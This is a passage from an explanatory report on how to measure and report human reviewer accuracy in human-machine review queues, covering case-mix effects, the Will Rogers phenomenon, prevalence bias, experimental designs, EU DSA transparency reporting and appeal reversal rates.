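Before automation, reviewers also decided cases of the kind that the machine now escalates, but those cases were scattered among the easy ones. The organisation can find them by running today's machine over the archive:

1. Draw a random sample of cases that reviewers decided before automation, and keep their original decisions.
2. Run today's machine on the sample with today's threshold, and pick out the cases it would have escalated.
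3. Score the old decisions on those cases against the reference standard used for today's decisions.
4. Compare the result with reviewers' accuracy on the cases the machine escalates now.

Suppose reviewers used to get 80% of such cases right. The fall then divides as follows:

effect of case mix = 95.2 − 80 = 15.2 points

effect of changed performance = 80 − 77 = 3 points

The first part comes from removing the easy cases, which made up 80% of the old queue and on which reviewers were 19 points more accurate than on the rest (0.8 × 19 = 15.2). Reviewer accuracy would have fallen by that much even if every reviewer had judged exactly as before. The other 3 points represent 60 extra errors in 2,000 cases, which lower team accuracy from 94.4% to 93.8%.

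Chance could account for much of a 3-point change. With 2,000 archived and 2,000 current cases, the margin of error is ±2.5 points, so the true change could be anything from half a point to 5.5 points. With 500 of each, the margin is ±5.1 points, so the replay can't show that performance changed at all.

The replay is also misleading if the machine was trained on the archived cases. It will be more confident about them than about new ones, so it will escalate too few, and those will probably be unusually hard. Reviewers' old accuracy will then look lower than it was, which can hide a real decline. The organisation should use archived cases that the developers kept out of training, and check what share of them the machine would have escalated. If the machine escalates 20% of new cases but only 12% of archived ones, either it was trained on archived cases or the incoming cases have changed.

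Small changes in the reference standard can also lower measured accuracy. If the old reference answers were all correct but today's are wrong on a random 5% of escalated cases, reviewers who are still right on 80% will score 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%, which would explain the whole 3-point drop. The safest course is to have the same adjudicators settle a mixture of old and new cases without knowing which are which. They should apply the rules that were in force when the reviewer decided, because a post that breaks this year's rules may have been acceptable last year.

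The mix of cases can also shift within the escalated group. Suppose a quarter of the archived escalated cases are close to the threshold. Reviewers were right on 90% of those and 76.7% of the rest. If only a tenth of today's escalated cases are close to the threshold, the standardisation formula gives an expected accuracy of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 76.7% = 78%. Harder cases then account for another 2 of the 3 points, leaving 1 point for changed reviewer performance.

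"Changed performance" therefore covers whatever the replay hasn't explained. This may include new staff, a higher daily quota, fraudsters who have learned to write more convincing claims, or an effect of the filtered queue on the reviewers.

### When coverage grows

Case mix keeps changing after automation begins, because operators tend to let the machine decide more cases as they come to trust it. Suppose the operator lets the machine decide the 500 borderline cases on which reviewers are right 90% of the time and the machine 92%.

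| | 80% coverage | 85% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 7,840 of 8,000 (98%) | 8,300 of 8,500 (97.6%) |
| Reviewers | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 1,150 of 1,500 (76.7%) |
| Team | 9,440 of 10,000 (94.4%) | 9,450 of 10,000 (94.5%) |

The reviewers lose 500 cases, of which they had decided 450 correctly, so they are left with 1,150 correct decisions out of 1,500. The machine takes over those 500 cases and gets 460 right, for a new total of 8,300 correct out of 8,500. Both accuracy figures fall, although neither the machine nor any reviewer has become less accurate on any kind of case. Team accuracy rises because the machine makes 10 fewer errors on those 500 cases than the reviewers did.

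Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, in which moving items from one group to another shifts both averages in the same direction. The name comes from a joke credited to the comedian Will Rogers, that the people who left Oklahoma for California during the Depression raised the average intelligence of both states. According to *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*, Feinstein, who co-wrote the 1978 article on spectrum bias, and his colleagues brought the term into medicine by applying it to lung cancer.

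*What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (2026) describes this effect in lung cancer surgery. When surgeons examine more lymph nodes, they find hidden spread in some patients whom they would otherwise have classed as free of it. These patients have a worse outlook than the rest of the group they leave and a better one than the group they join, so survival improves in both groups without any patient living longer. Survival across all patients doesn't change. Team accuracy is the comparable measure for a review queue, but it can rise or fall because moving a case between queues also changes who decides it.

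Both averages can also fall. *Urban health indicators and indices* describes a case where the highest value in one group is below the lowest value in another, so moving that highest item to the other group lowers both averages. The separation doesn't have to be that complete in a review queue. Both figures fall whenever reviewers are more accurate on the moved cases than on their queue as a whole (here 90% against 80%) and the machine is less accurate on them than on the cases it already decides (92% against 98%). Borderline cases will usually meet both conditions. If the operator later returns the 500 cases to the reviewers, both figures will rise again, and a manager might attribute the rise to a training course that happened to be held that month.

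After such a change, the replay has to use the new threshold. An analyst who still used the old one would expect 80%, see 76.7%, and wrongly report a decline of 3.3 points. Replacing the machine with a retrained version causes the same problem, since the new version will be unsure about different cases. To chart accuracy across several versions, the organisation can include only the cases that every version would have escalated. In the example, 1,500 cases go to reviewers under both thresholds, and reviewers' accuracy on those cases is 76.7% both before and after the change.

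### Whether the rest of the queue affects a decision

Replay and standardisation both assume that a reviewer's chance of getting a case right doesn't depend on the other cases in the queue. Archived hard cases were originally mixed in with easy ones, but today's arrive one after another. Several experiments have tested this assumption, and most found that the surrounding cases do affect accuracy, though not always in the same direction.

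The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues is the closest to a filtered queue. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 226 participants to judge a set of 150 deferred images, of which 50%, 90% or 10% were smooth galaxies. They drew every set from the same two pools of 135 smooth and 135 non-smooth images, so harder images can't explain the differences between the groups. In this table, the 0.78 and 0.65 for non-smooth images and all values in the last column are calculated from the published averages.

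| Set | Smooth images | Non-smooth images | Raw overall accuracy | Both types weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% smooth | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10% smooth | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The drop on smooth images from 0.72 to 0.62 was highly significant. The rise from 0.72 to 0.79 was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but it became significant when the researchers included the participants they had excluded for repeatedly leaving the browser tab.

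Reweighting overestimates accuracy here. Reweighting the results for the balanced set gives a predicted accuracy of 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.73 for the set with 90% smooth images, but participants scored 0.65.

The raw overall averages are also misleading because nine-tenths of each lopsided set's average comes from the type of galaxy on which people got worse, which obscures their better results on the rare type. These averages are about 10 points lower for people with lopsided sets, and Pesenti and colleagues do describe them as less accurate overall. But with both types weighted equally, the three groups differ by only 1 to 3 points, and the researchers' statistical model finds no significant overall effect of the set. The 0.65 is still the right figure for estimating how many errors such a queue would produce, but it isn't evidence that people lost the ability to tell the two types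 apart.

Pesenti and colleagues think the participants expected a more even split. Students on a multiple-choice test sometimes doubt a correct answer because they have given the same one several times in a row, and the participants may have done the same with the galaxies. In the lopsided sets, but not in the balanced one, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical answers were more often wrong than those who changed after a short run. The researchers present this analysis as exploratory.

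The effect may not be the same size in professionals. The participants were members of the public who had seen twelve example images, six of each type, and completed four practice trials. They received no feedback, and the task took about ten minutes. A moderator who has worked in the same queue for months would probably have learned that most of its posts are harmless. The experiment also varied only the balance between the two types, and every image was a deferred one, so it doesn't show what happens to accuracy on hard cases when the easy ones disappear.

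Experienced radiologists reacted in the opposite way. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) took 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists read them as a single list without being told how many cancers it contained. The researchers compared their readings with the original radiologists' decisions on the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

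| Same 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 80% |
| List with 50% cancers | 81% | 67% | 74% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that the list contained many cancers and began to flag more readily. Overall accuracy on these mammograms differed by only 6 points, because the rise in sensitivity partly offset the fall in specificity. The difference would be far larger in ordinary screening. If 1% of women had cancer, the original sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 98%, and those from the enriched list about 67%.

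The high share of cancers may not be the only reason for the change. The study's readers were different people from the original readers, and they couldn't see earlier mammograms or the women's biopsy history, which might have helped them dismiss harmless findings. They also knew that no woman would be called back because of their decisions.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems with a series of experiments in which people had to spot cancerous "blast" cells in microscope images. It first reanalyses data from students who had judged cells from a single set of 300 images, in blocks where blast cells made up between 10% and 90% of the total. The more blast cells a block contained, the less often students missed them and the more often they raised false alarms. At 10%, students missed 51.1%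 of the blast cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more than the average individual, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

This is the usual pattern, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, and the galaxy results contradict it. One difference is that the students knew the proportion before each block began, while the galaxy participants had to guess. People who know that positives are rare may reasonably want more evidence before reporting one, whereas people who expect an even split may start to doubt themselves when they keep giving the same answer. If that explanation is right, a filtered queue could have either effect, depending on how common reviewers believe positives are in it.

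*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* found that clinicians withheld significantly more needed treatments when they were told a model was deferring, 42% compared with 31%. Unnecessary treatments stayed at about 40%. Accuracy was 55%, which was not significantly below the 62% they reached without AI. The rise in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference. A reviewer's first weeks in a filtered queue may therefore be a poor guide to later performance.

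Every clinician saw three patients without AI first and the other six afterwards, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the difference. The study randomized only whether the later cases came with all of the model's predictions or with some withheld.

Tiredness may matter more once automation has removed the easy cases. A reviewer who handled 100 cases a day used to see about 20 hard ones, and will see 100 if the quota stays the same. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. They also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, even though all nine had passed the dataset's attention checks. They selected these nine because their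 accuracy fell, so the example doesn't show how common such declines are.

Some recent deferral systems try to allow for changes in human accuracy. Mou and colleagues' system checks whether a person's recent decisions were right before sending another case. They tested it on simulated experts, some of whom followed accuracy curves taken from real annotators. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes human accuracy depend on cumulative workload. Such systems also make measurement harder, because they send fewer cases to reviewers who are doing badly. Reviewers' average accuracy could then rise even if they tired as quickly as before. For a fair before-and-after comparison, the organisation should match decisions by time of day and by how many cases the reviewer had already handled.

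The replay results should list missed positives and false alarms separately, because together they can suggest which of these things has happened. If misses have fallen and false alarms have risen, as with the mammograms, reviewers have probably become more willing to call a case positive, and clearer instructions may be enough to correct this. If both have risen, the cause is more likely to be tiredness, inexperience or harder cases.

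### Designs that separate the causes

An organisation that plans ahead can learn more than it could from a replay. The simplest precaution is to give reviewers the same **fixed test cases** before and after the filter starts, so that a change in case mix can't explain a fall in accuracy. The comparison only works if reviewers don't remember the cases, so half the team can judge one set before the change and another set afterwards, while the other half does the reverse. Each set is then judged in both periods, but no reviewer sees a case twice.

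Detecting a small change takes a fairly large set of test cases. Suppose reviewers' answers on 200 cases change from right to wrong in 21 and from wrong to right in 15. Accuracy has fallen by 3 percentage points, but the margin of error is ±5.9 points. The organisation would need about 760 cases for a 3-point fall to exceed the margin.

Test cases can alter how people judge. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues randomly divided the users of a medical labelling app into groups. Two thirds of the images each person saw came from an ordinary stream of cell images, 20% of which were blasts. The rest were test images with known answers, and the app gave feedback on those. When blasts made up half of the test images instead of 20%, people missed fewer blasts in the ordinary stream and raised more false alarms there. This change also raised the share of blasts among all images from 20% to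 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts. To measure reviewers without influencing them, an organisation should keep test cases few, give no immediate feedback on them, and include positives in about the same proportion as the queue does.

Fixed test cases can show that performance changed but not whether the filter caused the change. A **staggered rollout** helps establish the cause, because some teams start to receive filtered cases while others still handle the full stream. The machine scores every case for both groups, so the organisation knows which of the unfiltered teams' cases the machine would have escalated. Suppose accuracy on such cases changes as follows (the numbers are invented).

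| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that starts to use the filter | 80% | 77% | −3 points |
| Team that still handles everything | 80% | 79% | −1 point |

Something that affects both teams, such as a new kind of fraud, has probably lowered each team's accuracy by about 1 point. The remaining 2 points are the estimated effect of the filter. This assumes that both teams would have changed by the same amount without the filter, which would no longer hold if, for example, one team got a new supervisor. It is safer to use many teams and randomize the order in which they start. The estimate is also imprecise because it depends on four percentages. Even with 2,000 cases behind each percentage, the margin of error is ±3.6 points.

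Random assignment of reviewers and cases to filtered and unfiltered queues gives the clearest answer. Without it, reviewers' own choices can bias the comparison, as happened in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The study compared about 260,000 German screening examinations that at least one radiologist read with AI support and about 200,000 that radiologists read without it. The radiologists chose which software to use for each examination. Some used the AI software for examinations that it had already tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers hadn't expected this, and they say it caused "severe selection bias".

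| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests, raw figures | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalled for more tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers found, raw figures | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |

In the raw figures, radiologists using AI recalled 16% more women. After the adjustment they recalled slightly fewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The adjustment gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, judging by who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. This was possible only because the software had computed its prediction for every woman, including those whose radiologists never saw it. Eisemann and colleagues checked the method with simulations and a placebo analysis, which found no sign of remaining bias. But weighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons why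 an examination ended up in one group, and random assignment would have made the adjustment unnecessary.

In a review queue, the organisation would randomly divide the cases that the machine escalates between two groups of reviewers. One group would receive only these cases. The other would receive them mixed with easy ones, in the same proportions as the full stream. Both groups would work in the same months under the same rules, so a difference in accuracy on the escalated cases would show the effect of the filtered queue. It would not show whether the cause was the lack of easy cases, the reviewers' knowledge that the machine had low confidence, or some other feature of that queue.

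The experiment takes a lot of reviewing because the second group has to review four easy cases for every hard one. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%, each group needs about 2,900 escalated cases, so the second group would review nearly 15,000 cases. If reviewers differ widely in skill, the experiment needs even more cases, unless every reviewer spends some weeks in each queue, in random order, so that their accuracy in the two queues can be compared. An organisation that already sends easy cases to reviewers as an audit sample could save some of this work by concentrating those cases in one group's queue.

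The result would affect how the organisation responds to the 3-point drop. If reviewers in the mixed queue still get 80% of the hard cases right, retraining them is unlikely to help, and the organisation could try shorter shifts or return some easy cases to the queue. If both groups score 77%, the filter didn't cause the drop, and the organisation should look at what else has changed since the archived decisions were made, starting with the rules, the staff and the cases.

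## Writing and checking an accuracy report

Regulators, customers and company boards usually can't run these checks themselves. They see only the figures an organisation publishes, which rarely include the accuracy of both the human reviewers and the automation on the same cases. Content moderation is a good example, because EU law now makes large platforms publish accuracy figures in a standard format.

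### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Under Article 15, as it appears in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations for providers of intermediary services*, providers must report at least once a year on how they moderate content. Their reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated systems, as well as the number of decisions they reversed after complaints.

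Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break down the accuracy of their automated systems by official EU language. These platforms must disclose the numbers, qualifications, language skills, training and support of their human moderators, but they do not have to report the moderators' accuracy.

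*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the templates for these reports. For each automated system, a platform must report accuracy, precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), and describe how it calculated them. A text field "may also provide additional information on the accuracy of human reviewers", so a platform can follow all the instructions without publishing anything about how often its reviewers are right.

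The instructions call for these three indicators "for automatically removed content", which can't be meant literally. If a platform looked only at posts its system had removed, accuracy and precision would be the same number, and recall would be 100% because of verification bias. The platform also has to include posts the system left up, and the instructions don't specify how to choose them.

Platforms must also count the measures (restrictions such as removals) they took by solely automated means and those they took without automation. These counts don't give coverage, because they omit decisions to leave a post alone, which are probably most of a machine's decisions. The template comes closer for notices, in which users report illegal content, because platforms count how many they processed automatically, whatever the outcome.

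### The first harmonised reports

The first reports in the new format covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) uses the volume of moderation decisions, not their accuracy, as its example of an easy comparison between platforms.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), collects the accuracy figures of eight large platforms. The next table shows four of them. The last column is calculated from the other three and gives the share of rule-breaking cases that a test set must have contained to produce them:

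share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 + recall ÷ precision − 2 × recall)

The formula works because every error is either a missed post or a wrong removal, and precision and recall determine how many of each there are per rule-breaking post. It assumes all three figures come from the same cases.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
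| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% (impossible) |

Facebook's system missed nearly half of the rule-breaking content and still has an accuracy of 100%, which is possible after rounding if such content is rare. A system that removed nothing would have the same accuracy as YouTube's. In a million posts with YouTube's case mix, about 10,800 would break the rules, and YouTube's system would catch about 16. That can hardly be everything YouTube does to find harmful videos, so its recall figure is probably based on an unusual definition.

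TikTok's figures imply that almost all the content in its test set broke the rules, so the system had hardly any harmless posts to leave up correctly. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one set of cases, even allowing for rounding.

Ranking these platforms by accuracy would therefore put Facebook first and TikTok near the bottom, mainly because their case mixes differ. Precision and recall are better for comparing platforms, but only if the platforms found their missed posts in the same way. Comparing one platform with itself over time is safer, if its definitions and the kinds of content it counts stay the same. None of these figures can be used to compare machines with reviewers.

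Comparisons by language are also limited. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country rather than language, X covered only seven languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Even the amount of automation is uncertain. Besides publishing transparency reports, platforms send records of individual moderation decisions to a public EU database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but didn't mark any decisions in the database as fully automated. The share of decisions that people made therefore appears different depending on the source.

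### TikTok's claim about automated enforcement

Company announcements can make automated systems look better than human reviewers without giving any figure for the reviewers' accuracy. According to Social Media Today, a trade publication, TikTok reported that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* adds that 97.6% of those automated decisions were "later confirmed as accurate". Both percentages are TikTok's own claims, and neither measures the accuracy of its human reviewers.

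They match the recall and precision in the table. If the 93.8% is the share of removed content that automation handled, it isn't recall in the usual sense, because it leaves out undetected rule-breaking posts. This would be verification bias again, and would also explain why the implied test set contains so little harmless content.

The 97.6% covers only removals that the system made on its own, so it isn't comparable with a figure for reviewers. TikTok also included comments in its total for the first time in the second half of the year, when it reported removing about 112 million pieces of content. TikTok (2025) had reported about 27.8 million for the first half. A change in accuracy between the two periods could therefore come from the new case mix.

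The reference standard matters even more. *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?* (Zornetta, 2024) reports that the "accuracy rate" in TikTok's first DSA reports was the share of content that TikTok did not reinstate after an appeal. If "confirmed as accurate" still had that meaning, every mistake that nobody appealed would count as a correct decision. If it meant that trained staff had rechecked a random sample without seeing the machine's answer, the 97.6% would be good evidence of precision. In that case, if both percentages apply to all 112 million removals, the machine wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months.

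To show that its automation is more accurate than its reviewers, a company would have to publish the accuracy of both on the same posts, including those the automation escalated, and state how much time and information the reviewers had.

### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. People appeal 20 of the wrong removals and 19 of the correct ones, and the platform decides every appeal correctly.

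| | Wrong removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Reversed | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Reversals are 51% of appeals (20 ÷ 39) and 2% of removals (20 ÷ 1,000), but the true error rate is 5% (50 ÷ 1,000). The 51% is too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The 2% is too low because 30 of the 50 people whose posts the platform wrongly removed never appealed. If the platform made its appeal form harder to find and only 10 of those 50 appealed, reversals would fall to 1% of removals even though moderation had not improved.

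Reversal rates are just as unreliable for comparing reviewers with a machine. Suppose each makes 1,000 removals, 50 of them wrong. The machine mostly removes spam, and only 10% of its wrong removals are appealed. Reviewers mostly handle political arguments, and 60% of their wrong removals are appealed. Reversals would be 0.5% of the machine's removals and 3% of the reviewers', although their error rates are the same. The DSA template doesn't allow this calculation, because it doesn't separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about human ones. HIIG's *Counting without accountability?* (2025), an analysis from a Berlin internet research institute, found that the 2024 reports similarly didn't connect decisions, complaints and automatic deletions.

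Appeals also reveal little about posts that a platform wrongly left up. Under the DSA, someone who reported a post can complain if the platform takes no action, but a harmful post that nobody reported doesn't lead to a complaint.

For example, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed about 175.3 million videos worldwide from October to December 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%. The share of wrong removals would be higher than this if many people didn't appeal, and the figure doesn't show how many didn't.

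Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes how hard such data are to interpret. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Reversals therefore more than doubled as a share of appeals, but may hardly have changed as a share of actions. Davy concludes that wrong removals probably increased somewhat, but that the data can't show how precise Meta's decisions were.

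Davy recounts that in 2019 an independent group of experts commissioned by Facebook recommended publishing reversal rates, but warned that these "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". The group also asked for precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook gave a non-committal reply, arguing that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. The DSA template now requires precision and recall for automated systems, but reporting them for human decisions remains optional.

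### Measuring precision and recall

Before the template existed, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argued in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that "accuracy" in the DSA should mean precision and recall. Violations were so rare in their data that even a simple classifier reached a plain accuracy of 95%. They also argued on legal grounds that low precision interferes with freedom of expression, because it means that a platform removes many permissible posts.

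Precision is fairly easy to measure, because the platform only has to recheck a random sample of its removals. If 20 of 400 were wrong, the error rate among removals would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%.

Recall takes a lot of work to measure because the platform also has to find the posts it missed. If 1% of posts break the rules, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 10 that do. If the system had caught 8 of those 10, the confidence interval for its recall would run from 44% to 97%. Wei and colleagues treat this burden as a legal question too, because the EU's protection of the freedom to conduct a business requires any burden on platforms to be proportionate.

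Their solution is stratified sampling, in which a classifier sorts posts into groups and people label more posts in the groups where violations are likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 5% of posts with the highest scores contain 80% of the violations. If about one in six posts in that group breaks the rules, labelling 1,000 of them would find about 160 violations, instead of 10 in a random sample. The platform still has to sample the other 95% of posts and weight the results, as in an audit of easy cases. Otherwise, it would miss the violations its classifier can't recognise.

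### Customer service

Companies that use chatbots often compare customer satisfaction scores for the bot and for staff, although the two handle different requests. Pine (2022), in *bot CSAT vs. human CSAT*, warns that staff scores may fall if automation takes the "easy wins" and leaves staff with the difficult problems. Pine wrote this for Ada, which sells customer-service automation, so it is a vendor's explanation rather than independent evidence that scores fall.

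Pine recommends reporting the two scores separately, but separate scores can still mislead. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 requests are password resets and 300 are billing disputes.

| | Password resets | Billing disputes | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle everything | 90% satisfied | 60% satisfied | 81% |
| Bot handles the resets | 85% satisfied (bot) | 60% satisfied (staff) | 77.5% |

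The bot has lowered overall satisfaction by 3.5 points, because staff would have satisfied more of the customers who needed resets. The separate scores, 85% for the bot and 60% for staff, make the bot look much better. Combining them, which Pine advises against, reveals the fall. To compare the bot and staff directly, the company could send a random sample of resets to staff.

Satisfaction is also a poor reference standard for whether the answer was right. As Pine notes, a customer who didn't get an answer may still give a kind employee a good rating, and some customers dislike a bot even if it solves their problem. To measure accuracy, a company should check whether the problem was solved, for example by seeing whether the customer had to get in touch again about it.

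### A model report

The next table is a one-page report on the invented queue of 10,000 cases. It adds some details, also invented, that a real report would need.

| Item | Result | 95% interval or details |
|---|---|---|
| Period and system | One month | One model version, with a threshold of 0.95 throughout |
| Coverage | 80% | The machine decided 8,000 of 10,000 cases |
| Case mix, escalated cases | 20% positive | 400 of 2,000 cases |
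| Reviewers on escalated cases | 80% right | 78.2% to 81.8%; 100 missed positives and 300 false alarms |
| Machine on the same cases | 60% right | 57.9% to 62.1%; 200 missed positives and 600 false alarms |
| Gain on escalated cases | 20 points | 17.4 to 22.6 points |
| Gain on the 500 cases nearest the threshold | −2 points | −5.3 to +1.3 points |
| Audit sample | 400 easy cases | Random selection with a probability of 5%; 12 cases were positive |
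| Reviewers on audited cases | 99% right | 97.5% to 99.7% |
| Machine on audited cases | 98% right | 96.1% to 99.1% |
| Team accuracy | 94.4% | 92.9% to 95.3% |
| Machine alone, all cases | 90.4% | 88.9% to 91.3% |
| Reviewers alone, all cases | 95.2% | 94.0% to 95.8%, if they would judge as well in an unfiltered queue |
| Reference standard | Blinded experts | Two per case, with a third for the 360 escalated cases on which they disagreed |
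| Working conditions | One reviewer per case | Two minutes on average, with the full case file and without the machine's answer |
| Excluded cases | None | |

The intervals for all cases reflect only the uncertainty in the audit, which is nearly all of the total uncertainty. The report doesn't give sensitivity on easy cases, because 12 positives are too few to estimate it usefully. None of the accuracy figures corrects for mistakes by the experts. 18% of escalated cases needed a third opinion, which indicates how many were open to dispute.

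A summary for senior managers should begin with the comparison on escalated cases, 80% for reviewers and 60% for the machine, followed by the team's 94.4%. It should not put the machine's 98% next to the reviewers' 80%, even with a note that the cases differ, because readers will remember the numbers without the note.

An organisation that has no audit sample or shadow predictions should keep the rows for them and write "not measured". Without those rows, the report would look complete even though it can't support a comparison.

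### Signs of a misleading report

| Sign | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| The machine's accuracy appears next to the reviewers' | Did both judge the same cases? |
| Accuracy is close to 100% and positives are rare | What would a system score if it called every case negative? |
| Recall is high, with no account of missed cases | Who checked a random sample of the cases the machine cleared? |
| Accuracy, precision and recall don't fit together | Do all three figures come from one set of cases? |
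| Reversals on appeal appear as an error rate | How many wrong decisions did nobody appeal? |
| Someone "confirmed" the machine's decisions | Who was it, and could they see the machine's answer? |
| Reviewers' accuracy fell after a system change | How accurate were they before on the cases the machine now escalates? |
| The total number of decisions jumped | Did the organisation start to count new kinds of case? |
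| The human figure comes from a test or an old study | Did those people have the same time and information as reviewers at work? |
| The report leaves out unclear cases | How many were there, and how did each side do on them? |
| Percentages appear without counts or intervals | How many cases, and how many positives, are behind each figure? |
| A large average gain justifies keeping the threshold | What is the gain on the cases nearest the threshold? |

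An outside reader can check whether the published figures fit together, but answering most of these questions requires the organisation's own records. Davy suggests that regulators and civil society press the largest platforms to report precision and recall in the yearly risk assessments that the DSA requires. Researchers approved by regulators can also request internal data under Article 40. They should ask for the machine's stored answers on escalated cases as well as the reviewers' decisions.
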